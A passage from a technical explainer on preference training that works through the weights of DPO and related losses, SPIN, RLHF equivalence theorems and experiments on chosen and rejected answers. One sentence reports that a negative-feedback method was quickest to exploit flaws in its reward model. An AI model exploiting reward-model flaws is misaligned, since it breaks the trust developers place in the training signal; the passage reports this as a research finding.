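For the pair in which D beats A, with $\beta = 1$, the margin starts at 0, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and would rise to 0.88 if the margin fell to −2 instead. DPO therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that, in practice, a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate.

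The ranking is relative to the reference model, which gives A ten times as often as D. At a margin of 2, the weight has already fallen by three quarters, but the ratio of D to A has grown only by a factor of 7.4, so the policy still gives A more often than D.

The constant $\beta$ scales the weight and determines how fast it shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair starts with a weight of 0.05, and the ratio of D to A has to grow by a factor of about 500 million before the margin reaches 2. For answers of 200 tokens, that is a change of only about 10% per token.

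If the dataset always records D as the winner, the weight never reaches zero and the margin keeps growing. Noisy judgments give it a stopping point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 3 means that D wins with probability $p = 0.953$. When A wins instead, the same formula pushes the other way with weight $\sigma(m)$. The average weight on D is then

$$\beta\,\big[p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m)\big] = \beta\,\big[p - \sigma(m)\big]$$

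and A has the same weight with the opposite sign. The bracket is the difference between how often D wins and how often the policy's implicit rewards predict that it will. It is 0.45 at the start, 0.07 at a margin of 2 and zero at a margin of 3, which is the ideal policy's margin for this pair. At a margin of 4 it is −0.03, and training pulls the margin back.

Most real datasets contain each pair only once, so the pair's own label doesn't limit how large its margin can grow. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes one fix, Reward-aware Preference Optimization. It replaces $p$ with $\sigma(c)$, where $c$ is a scaled gap between the two answers' scores from a reward model, so even a single comparison has a finite target.

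### Three departures from reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression assigns each answer a non-negative weight before fitting starts. In DPO, the two weights in each pair sum to zero, so one is negative, and both depend on the current policy.

The weights on the two answers sum to zero, so the gradients from any opening they share cancel exactly. If both answers begin with the same twenty tokens, those tokens don't affect the update, whereas SFT on the chosen answer would make them more probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, point out that a loss on the margin doesn't specify how either answer's own probability should change. Both can fall during training, as a later section discusses.

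The weight's dependence on the current policy can be separated from its dependence on the labels. The average weight $p - \sigma(m)$ equals $(p - \tfrac12) - (\sigma(m) - \tfrac12)$, where the first term stays fixed throughout training and the second doesn't involve the labels. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) prove that, given unlimited data, the whole DPO gradient splits this way. One part is a log-likelihood gradient in which each answer has a fixed weight, its win rate minus one half. The other is the gradient of a regularizer that doesn't depend on the labels.

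For the four answers, suppose both members of each pair come from the reference model. The fixed weights are then −0.15 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.38 for D. A policy with one adjustable score per answer, trained on these weights alone, would end up always answering C. D has the larger weight, but C appears three times as often in the data, so its total weight is about twice D's. The regularizer pulls every margin back toward zero, and with it training ends at the ideal policy. DPO is thus a supervised loss with fixed, signed weights plus a regularizer that has a large effect on the result.

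Averaged over the data, the first DPO step is proportional to the first step of SFT with each answer weighted by its win rate, but the two methods diverge after that. At the first step, the policy still equals the reference model, so the regularizer's gradient is zero. Adding one half to every weight turns the weights into win rates, which are never negative. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the log-likelihood gradient averages to zero over a policy's own answers, whose probabilities must sum to one.

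### The weights in DPO's relatives

For any loss $f(m)$ on the DPO margin, the survey by Wang and colleagues gives the weight as $-\beta f'(m)$. Choosing a loss therefore means choosing how the weights fade, and researchers have tried many shapes:

- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss that aims at a fixed gap.
- SLiC-HF, or Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback, uses a hinge loss, which is zero beyond a threshold.
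- SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *SimPO* (2024), drops the reference model and divides each log-likelihood by the answer's length.
- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) labels single answers as good or bad, and takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh losses against gains.
- Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines SFT with a comparison of the two answers' odds. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, give the objective from which its weights below follow.

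In the table, $h$ is the DPO margin divided by $\beta$, and $g$ is the chosen answer's log-likelihood minus the rejected one's. $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the two answers' lengths in tokens, and $s$ is $\beta$ times the gap in log-likelihood per token. For KTO, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the implicit rewards minus a reference point that the algorithm estimates from each batch. For ORPO, $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the answers' probabilities and $o$ is the gap in their log-odds. The remaining symbols ($\delta$, $\gamma$ and the $\lambda$s) are constants that the developer sets.

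| Method | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected | Do the weights fade as the margin grows? | Plain SFT term? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ | Yes, but never to zero | No |
| IPO | $1/\beta - 2h$ | $-(1/\beta - 2h)$ | Yes, to zero at $h = 1/(2\beta)$, then they change sign | No |
| SLiC-HF | 1 if $g < \delta$, otherwise 0 | −1 if $g < \delta$, otherwise 0 | They drop to zero all at once | Yes, with weight $\lambda$ |
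| SimPO | $(\beta/L_w)\,\sigma(\gamma - s)$ | $-(\beta/L_l)\,\sigma(\gamma - s)$ | Yes, but never to zero | No |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\beta\,\sigma(a_w)\sigma(-a_w)$ | $-\lambda_U\beta\,\sigma(a_l)\sigma(-a_l)$ | No shared margin; each fades as its own $a$ moves away from zero in either direction | No |
| ORPO | $1 + \lambda\sigma(-o)/(1-p_w)$ | $-\lambda\sigma(-o)/(1-p_l)$ | The comparison part fades, the 1 does not | Yes, with weight 1 |

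IPO's weights change sign by design, to keep the margin from growing without limit. DPO's margin can do this when one answer always wins, and the pull toward the reference model then stops working. With $\beta = 1$, IPO's weight on the chosen answer starts at 1, falls to zero at a margin of 0.5 and is −3 at a margin of 2, so a chosen answer can have a negative weight too.

KTO's weights are largest near the reference point, so it hardly pushes down a bad answer that the policy strongly favours, whereas DPO would push hardest on a pair in which such an answer was rejected. In SimPO, the weights on the chosen and rejected answers sum to zero only when the answers are equally long. If the rejected answer is twice as long, its weight is half the size of the chosen answer's. The reason *SimPO* gives is that DPO adds up gradients over tokens, so longer answers produce larger updates and can dominate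 training.

How quickly the weight on a pair fades can affect results. Alfano and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design losses for simulated control tasks. The losses it found kept updating the model on a pair for longer than the standard losses did, continuing long after the chosen behaviour had become more probable than the rejected one.

### Why a negative weight is not ordinary supervised learning

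A log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so an SFT loss with positive weights can't fall below zero. The policy that minimizes it is the weighted data distribution, rescaled to sum to one. A negative weight removes the lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3 times the size of the weight, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by the same amount. There is also no target policy, as Wang and colleagues note in their study of negative learning, because the loss specifies which answer should become less probable but not what should replace it.

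A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. When SFT trains on a token with probability $p$, it raises the token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, so the updates shrink as the token becomes certain. A fixed negative weight lowers the logit in proportion to $1-p$ instead, so the updates grow toward their maximum as the token becomes rare.

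Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make models repeat themselves less, avoids this by minimizing $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token, where $p$ is the token's probability. This loss is zero when $p$ is zero. The update is the token's log-likelihood gradient multiplied by a weight of $-p/(1-p)$, which shrinks toward zero as the token becomes less likely. The weight is −9 at a probability of 0.9, −1 at 0.5 and about −0.01 at 0.01.

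DPO's weight on a rejected answer depends on the margin instead. The loss cannot go below zero, but a policy can approach zero by making the rejected answer ever rarer without making the chosen one more common. Negative Preference Optimization, a method for making models forget things, keeps only the rejected half of DPO. Its weight is −1 at the start and about −0.24 once the answer's implicit reward has fallen to −2. Like unlikelihood training, it penalizes the unwanted answer less as that answer becomes rarer, but it measures rarity relative to the reference model.

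### The policy gradient has negative weights too

In REINFORCE, the negative weights come from the baseline. With the reference model's average reward of 0.75 as the baseline, the weights on A to D are −0.75, 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25. Negative weights do little harm here because REINFORCE samples answers from the current policy. Adding a constant to every weight therefore leaves the average update unchanged, so the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give the same average update. Once an answer becomes rare, the policy seldom produces it, so training seldom pushes it down further.

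A fixed dataset has neither protection. In the four-answer example, training with the win-rate weights on a fixed sample from the reference model, without DPO's regularizer, leads to a policy that always answers C. Training with the same weights on fresh answers from the current policy leads to one that always answers D, the best answer. A training method therefore has to specify where the answers come from as well as their weights.

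*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* studies the range between these cases by varying the baseline $V$ that REINFORCE subtracts from the reward. Raising $V$ penalizes poor answers more, and lowering it emphasizes good ones more. When the answers come from another policy, the method is guaranteed to improve the policy being trained if $V$ is no higher than the expected reward. According to the paper, training on fresh answers can safely use both positive and negative rewards, while training on older data does better by relying more on positive ones.

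### Negative examples in the EM derivation

The expectation-maximization argument leads to filtered cloning, which discards rejected answers. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (also titled *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*), found a way to bring them in. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that a judge accepts an answer. Replacing it with one minus the probability of rejection gives

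$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[a(y)\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(1-a(y))\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The last term lowers the probability of rejected answers. The term before it rewards the policy for imitating everything the reference model writes, which is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalizing the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. If the rejected answers have a total weight of one, the weight on this penalty is exactly one divided by the share of answers that the judge rejects.

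When the judge accepts C and D, the rejected share is 0.8 and the penalty's weight is 1.25. Imitating the reference model with weight 1.25 contributes 0.625, 0.375, 0.1875 and 0.0625 to the four answers. Subtracting the rejected answers removes 0.625 from A and 0.375 from B, which leaves only C and D, in a ratio of three to one. Filtered cloning reaches the same policy, so the negative form is so far just a rearrangement of it.

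The practical algorithm replaces the exact weight with a constant $\beta$ that the developer tunes. When $\beta$ is 2, the rejected answers only become less common, and the policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.375, 0.225, 0.3 and 0.1. When $\beta$ is 1, A has a net negative weight and the loss has no lower bound. Consistent with this, policies that learned only from rejected actions in simulated control tasks needed a $\beta$ above 1, and without the penalty they could quickly collapse. Policies that learned only from accepted actions did about equally well at every setting.

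In most of these experiments, learning from rejected examples alone gives, on average, the same update as imitating the accepted answers. The policy produced four answers at a time and the algorithm rejected the worst two, so the exact weight is 2, which is also the default for the reject-only runs.

The full algorithm gives equal weight to both kinds of example and sets $\beta$ to 0.5. An answer's net weight is then negative if it ranks in the top two less than a quarter of the time, so this version goes beyond filtered cloning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2B, a small language model, with 500,000 prompts and a reward model to score the answers. It learned faster than training on either kind of example alone and was competitive with DPO. It was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model.

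The result was more striking in a robot-stacking experiment that used 140,000 recorded episodes, with accept or reject labels on the actions in the first 40,000. Imitating everything earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted actions earned 27. Imitating everything while making the rejected actions less likely earned 77, and adding the accepted actions raised that to 93. Filtering can remove only labelled bad actions, while negative weights can also counteract similar actions in the unlabelled episodes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues caution that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

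### Do the weights explain DPO's success?

Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, suspects that DPO works through some mix of luck, randomness and hyperparameter tuning, including the choice of when to stop. One of his arguments is that the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the loss starts near zero and there is little to learn. This is true of the hinge-loss variant he analyses, but in DPO itself every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and half the maximum weight.

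Cho's point about the reference model is stronger. DPO's starting weight is the same for every pair, whether the model already prefers the chosen answer or strongly prefers the rejected one. If the formula left out the reference model and $\beta$ were 1, the pair "D beats A" would start with a weight of 0.91, while a pair the model already ranked correctly by the same ratio would start at 0.09. Cho notes that SimPO makes essentially this change.

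Cho's earlier post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, argues that training on fixed pairs gives no reason for the good answers in the dataset to become more probable than arbitrary text outside it. This follows from the weights summing to zero. Cho proposes drawing both answers from the current policy and minimizing the expected DPO loss, which adds a term that shifts the policy toward pairs it already ranks well. Taken literally, though, this objective penalizes a policy for settling on the best answer. A policy that always answered D would have a loss of 0.693, because it would only compare D with itself, while one that split evenly between A and D would have a loss of about 0.45.

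Neither post reports an experiment, so the claim about luck remains a suspicion. The claim about stopping is better supported, because the margin on a pair with one recorded label can keep growing as long as training continues. Alfano and colleagues note that developers usually run DPO for only a few passes through the data, to limit how much probability moves to answers outside the dataset.

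## When do preference training and supervised learning arrive at the same model?

Unlike imitation, DPO uses negative weights, but two methods with different updates can still end at the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on preference pairs have the same solution under certain conditions, with or without a reference model. They also prove that SFT makes the same average updates as a variant of SPIN, which pairs each good answer with one of the model's own.

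### RLHF as maximum likelihood

The simplest theorem leaves out the reference model and sets $\beta = 1$. In this setting, RLHF first fits a reward model to the preference labels, then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads probability across answers. The direct route skips the reward model and treats $\log\pi(y)$ as the reward of answer $y$, adjusting the policy until the Bradley-Terry model makes the recorded labels as likely as possible. Swamy and colleagues show that both routes lead to the same policy if every available reward model is the log-probability of some available policy, and vice versa.

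The proof takes two steps. First, fitting the reward model and training the policy directly minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, and the fitted reward is $\hat r(y) = \log\hat\pi(y)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly trained policy. Second, reinforcement learning maximizes reward plus entropy, which is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to a distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$. That distribution is $\hat\pi$, which is one of the available policies, so reinforcement learning returns $\hat\pi$, where the divergence is zero.

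A second theorem includes the reference model again and shows that RLHF and DPO have the same solution. For the four answers with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the policy that best fits the labels without a reference model gives probabilities of 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293, which is the ideal policy from before. The theorem needs an extra assumption, called realizability, that the network can represent the best policy both with and without the reference model. Both parts are needed because a network that can represent two distributions can't necessarily represent their product.

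### The likelihood of labels and the likelihood of answers

It is easy to misread "RLHF is maximum likelihood" as "RLHF is SFT", since SFT also maximizes a likelihood. But SFT maximizes the likelihood of the answers, and these theorems concern the likelihood of the preference labels. Without a reference model and with $\beta = 1$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins is $\pi(y_w)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$. The SFT loss on a chosen answer therefore splits in two:

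$$-\log\pi(y_w) = -\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)} \;-\; \log\big[\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)\big]$$

The first term, the label loss, depends only on how the policy divides its probability between the two answers. The second term appears only in SFT and rewards the policy for giving either answer, including the rejected one.

Suppose the data compare only C and D, and D wins 73% of the time. SFT on the winners produces a policy that answers C 27% of the time and D 73%. Any policy that makes D 2.72 times as likely as C minimizes the label loss, even one that answers A 99% of the time. The theorem still holds for such sparse data, but it guarantees only that RLHF and direct training have the same set of solutions. Two training runs can reach different solutions in that set. So neither theorem shows that DPO is a form of imitation.

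### SPIN and SFT

The third theorem does involve SFT. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN to get more out of an SFT dataset without collecting preferences. SPIN treats each answer in the dataset as chosen and the model's own answer to the same prompt as rejected. It trains on these pairs with a DPO-style loss, using the previous version of the model as the reference, then repeats the process with newly generated answers.

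Swamy and colleagues analyse a variant of preference training with a linear loss, which gives the two answers in every pair fixed weights of equal size and opposite sign. If the rejected answers come from the current policy, their gradients average to zero, as the baseline term does in REINFORCE, leaving only the SFT gradient. This result needs no assumption about what the model can represent, but it holds only on average, and in a finite batch the rejected answers add noise.

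SPIN as Chen and colleagues run it meets neither condition. They freeze the model that writes the rejected answers during each round, and they avoid the linear loss because it has no lower bound. Combining a linear loss with a frozen opponent would go badly. Suppose the dataset comes from the ideal policy and the rejected answers come from the reference model. D makes up 29% of the dataset and 5% of the rejected answers, the largest excess of any answer, so a policy with one adjustable score per answer would end up always answering D, whereas SFT would train it to answer D 29% of the time.

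With the logistic loss that SPIN actually uses, Chen and colleagues show that an exact round takes the policy from $\pi_t$ to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$ in DPO. At $\lambda = 1$, a single round reproduces the data distribution, which is also the SFT solution. Smaller values overshoot. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the first round in the four-answer example raises D to 0.65, the second returns the policy to the reference model, and the rounds alternate between these two policies forever. Each exact round multiplies the policy's error, measured in log-probability ratios, by $1 - 1/\lambda$, so the rounds converge only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that the data distribution is the right place to stop, which is not a guarantee of getting there.

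The SPIN experiments test fairly directly whether a shared target produces a shared model. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had SFT on 200,000 dialogues. Two more passes of SFT over those dialogues raised its average benchmark score by less than 1%. SPIN, using 50,000 prompts from the same dataset, raised the score from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the loss, the rejected answers and the repeated rounds, but the resulting models clearly differed.

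### Does SFT search for a reward?

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang and colleagues derive SFT from the problem of matching an expert's behaviour, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The match is measured by an f-divergence (a family of measures that includes KL). A standard duality argument turns this problem into a search for a reward function, which involves finding the best policy for each reward under the KL penalty. This inner problem is the RLHF objective, so its solution ties the reward to the policy's log-ratio in the usual way. If the divergence is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, substituting this solution leaves the average log-likelihood of the expert's answers, which is the SFT objective.

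The weak step in the proof is the choice of total variation. The duality argument replaces a divergence with its convex conjugate. For total variation this is $f^*(t) = t$, but only for $t$ between −½ and ½, so the reward has to stay within that range. The proof includes a restriction of this kind and drops it in the next line. With $\beta = 1$ and each answer treated as a single choice, the restriction would allow training to change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most 2.72. SFT has no such limit, and on a dataset drawn from the ideal policy it changes the odds of D against A by a factor of 20.

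Without the restriction, the argument is valid for a different divergence, one that is zero when the policy equals the expert and infinite otherwise. Using that divergence requires the policy to copy the expert exactly, so the derivation assumes its conclusion that SFT does this. The other assumption, that the starting policy is optimal for some initial reward, is harmless because every policy has an implicit reward.

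Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that SFT and DPO conflict. When they alternated the two, the model's win rate (adjusted for answer length) on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, reached 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three DPO stages and fell to about 5% after the SFT stage that followed each one. They call the two objectives "inherently conflicting" in this setting. The SFT and DPO stages used different data, though, so some of the conflict may come from the data.

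Another of their experiments shows how much DPO depends on the model it starts from. SFT has no KL penalty, so they lowered the SFT learning rate to keep the model closer to its starting point. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%, with the DPO settings unchanged. DPO's ideal policy is a reweighting of the reference model, so two SFT runs that produce different models give DPO different targets, even with identical preference pairs.

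### Does RLHF imitate the chosen answers?

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue from the other side, that RLHF is secretly imitation of the chosen answers. They start with a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$ and fit the reward $r$ by maximizing the likelihood of the chosen answers. The loss on one of them is

$$-r(y_w) + \log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$$

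plus a constant. The sum runs over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model in the sum with a distribution split evenly between the two answers in the pair. Up to another constant, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, which is exactly how RLHF fits its reward model. Reinforcement learning then brings the policy to the fitted distribution by minimizing the reverse KL divergence. They conclude that at $\beta = 1$ the solution of RLHF is the distribution of chosen answers.

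The four answers are a counterexample. Suppose both members of every pair come from the reference model and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Chosen answers | 0.351 | 0.337 | 0.224 | 0.088 |
| Ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 |

With unlimited data and exact optimization, SFT on the chosen answers produces the model in the second row, while RLHF and DPO produce the one in the third. An answer's share of the chosen answers is its reference probability times twice its win rate, so SFT can at most double the answer's probability, a limit that preference optimization doesn't have.

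The error comes from replacing the full sum with a sum over only the two answers in the pair. The full sum would give a fitted reward gap of 0.91 between D and A, which is enough to reproduce the chosen answers, while the two-answer sum gives 3, the true gap. Xiao and colleagues attribute SFT's weaker results in practice to limited data and computation, but here the targets differ even without those limits.

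They extend the argument to DPO by assuming that the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the reference model. But rejected answers are unrepresentative because each one lost a comparison. For example, D makes up 5% of the reference model's answers but only 1.2% of the rejected ones. The assumption would hold if the rejected answer were sampled from the reference model independently of the chosen one. SPIN builds its pairs this way, so their argument describes SPIN well but is a poor description of ordinary preference data.

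Xiao and colleagues also propose a new loss, Direct Imitation Learning. In a summarization test, GPT-4 preferred summaries from a model trained with this loss to those of the SFT model 75% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO. This result favours the loss, whose derivation doesn't rely on the claim about RLHF.

### One target, two approximations

Imitation with weights of $e^{r/\beta}$ and RLHF both aim for the same ideal policy, but imitation minimizes the forward KL to that policy, while RLHF minimizes the reverse KL. They can produce very different results when the model can't represent the ideal policy.

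Suppose the prompt is a request for a two-word greeting, and the policy must sample each word independently of the other. "Good morning" and "Hello there" each have a reward of 3.9, while the mixtures "Good there" and "Hello morning" have zero reward. The reference model produces all four equally often, and $\beta = 1$.

| Greeting | Reference | Ideal policy | Weighted imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
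|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Hello there | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Good there | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Hello morning | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

Weighted imitation matches how often each word appears under the ideal policy, so it puts "good" first half the time and "morning" second half the time. The policy can't coordinate the two words, so half of its greetings mix the two good ones, and training has changed nothing. Reinforcement learning settles on one good greeting, determined by chance, and almost never gives the other. Weighted imitation minimizes the forward KL (0.60, versus 2.96 for reinforcement learning), while reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL (0.67, versus 1.27 for weighted imitation).

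If the greetings were two reasonable views on a disputed question, imitation would risk mixing them incoherently, and reinforcement learning would risk dropping one.

DPO also leaves this policy unchanged, because "Good" appears equally often in winning and losing greetings, as does every other word. This result fits what *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues, that DPO corresponds to minimizing the forward KL. It counts against the description by Xiao and colleagues of DPO as minimizing the reverse KL. It is also consistent with the theorem that RLHF and DPO have the same solution, since the ideal policy isn't available here and so realizability fails. If the reward model were as limited as the policy and could only add up one score per word, it would give all four greetings the same reward, and RLHF would also leave the policy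 unchanged.

With enough samples, supervised training can move the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning, regardless of which distributions the policy can represent. Ji and colleagues do this by drawing several answers from the SFT model and forming two distributions over them, one from the rewards and one from the policy's log-ratios. They then minimize the reverse KL between the two by gradient descent.

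How readily a policy settles on one answer also depends on $\beta$. In the greeting example, reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged at $\beta = 2$ and starts to favour one greeting once $\beta$ falls below about 1.95. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general reason: as $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in distance from the reference model. A real language model would avoid the problem in the greeting example because its choice of second word depends on the first. But the paper notes that models that write one token at a time have difficulty giving only valid answers while keeping the reference model's proportions among them, and in some cases provably can't. It predicts that a small $\beta$ will then push training toward narrow policies that reliably give valid answers.

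Minimizing the forward KL would preserve variety, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that this requires samples from the ideal policy. Weighted imitation avoids that requirement by reweighting answers sampled from the reference model, which works only if the sample includes good ones.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

- Exact optimization. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum. With only one label per pair, there is often no optimum to reach.

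- Full coverage. Raheja and Pochhi's survey reports a proof that DPO needs data covering the answers of every possible policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those of the best one. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) likewise finds that DPO can fail under partial coverage. The relevant constant is at least one over the probability of the rarest answer in the data. It is 20 for the four answers, but astronomically large for a language model that can write millions of different paragraphs.

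- Unlimited capacity. Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. This makes the two similar in size, but it doesn't mean they can express the same functions. The reward model scores a finished answer all at once, while the policy's score is a sum over tokens, each of which it has to predict from the text so far.

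- Bradley-Terry labels. Swamy and colleagues concede that this model is unreasonable when labels come from many raters. Their theorems survive, because RLHF and DPO fit the same wrong model and reach the same wrong policy. In the earlier three-answer cycle, if each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three the same reward, and both methods leave the reference model's proportions among them unchanged. Raheja and Pochhi add that pairwise comparisons can't reveal which groups of raters hold which preferences, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more answers.

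## What does a model learn from the rejected answers?

The convergence results mostly concern pairs in which a judge compares two answers from the same model. Developers also often take the chosen answer from a strong source and the rejected one from a weak source. Two studies examined how much each source matters, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports improving models with chosen answers so weak that imitating them made the models worse.

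### The ideal policy for independent pairs

Suppose the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. The data contain this pair with $a$ chosen at a rate proportional to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and with $b$ chosen at a rate proportional to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. So $a$ wins this share of their comparisons:

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

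This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards predict these win rates exactly, which means that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ up to a constant. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues prove the same formula by showing that the derivative of the loss is zero at this policy. The formula requires the chosen and rejected answers to be independent, but it doesn't require a judge or assume anything about one. When a judge picks the winner from two of the reference model's answers, the chosen and rejected answers depend on each other, so the formula is only approximate. For the four answers A to D at $\beta = 1$, it gives 0.186, 0.265, 0.307 and 0.242, while DPO's actual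 solution is 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293.

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the ideal policy is $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen answers. DPO then has the same end point as SFT on the chosen answers, as in SPIN's one-round result. Pan and colleagues cite this case to support their view that a model can't be expected to write much better answers than the chosen ones. But this result depends on $\beta$, and their experiments use $\beta = 0.1$. That raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to the tenth power, so an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of 1,024 instead of 2.

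They also use the formula to argue that the rejected answers often matter little. If two sets of rejected answers differ only in answers that the source of the chosen answers almost never gives, the ratio for those answers is close to zero with either set, and the two ideal policies are nearly the same.

### Varying the chosen and rejected answers separately

Pan and colleagues tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. They gathered five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. Then they ran DPO on different combinations of these ranks. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality), MMLU (factual knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

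| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| DPO, best over medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, high over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
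| DPO, medium over worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over the model's own fresh answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

Improving the chosen answers from low to best quality raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answers from high to worst quality raised them by only 2.9. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points. In a further test, raising the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected answers about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 from widening the gap with the chosen answers unchanged.

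The other benchmarks favour the chosen answers less clearly. Averaged over all five, better chosen answers add 4.4 points and worse rejected ones add 2.3. But "high over worst" beats "best over high" on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2, so a worse rejected answer often helped more than a better chosen one. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected answers get worse, but on UltraFeedback three of the five scores improve at every step.

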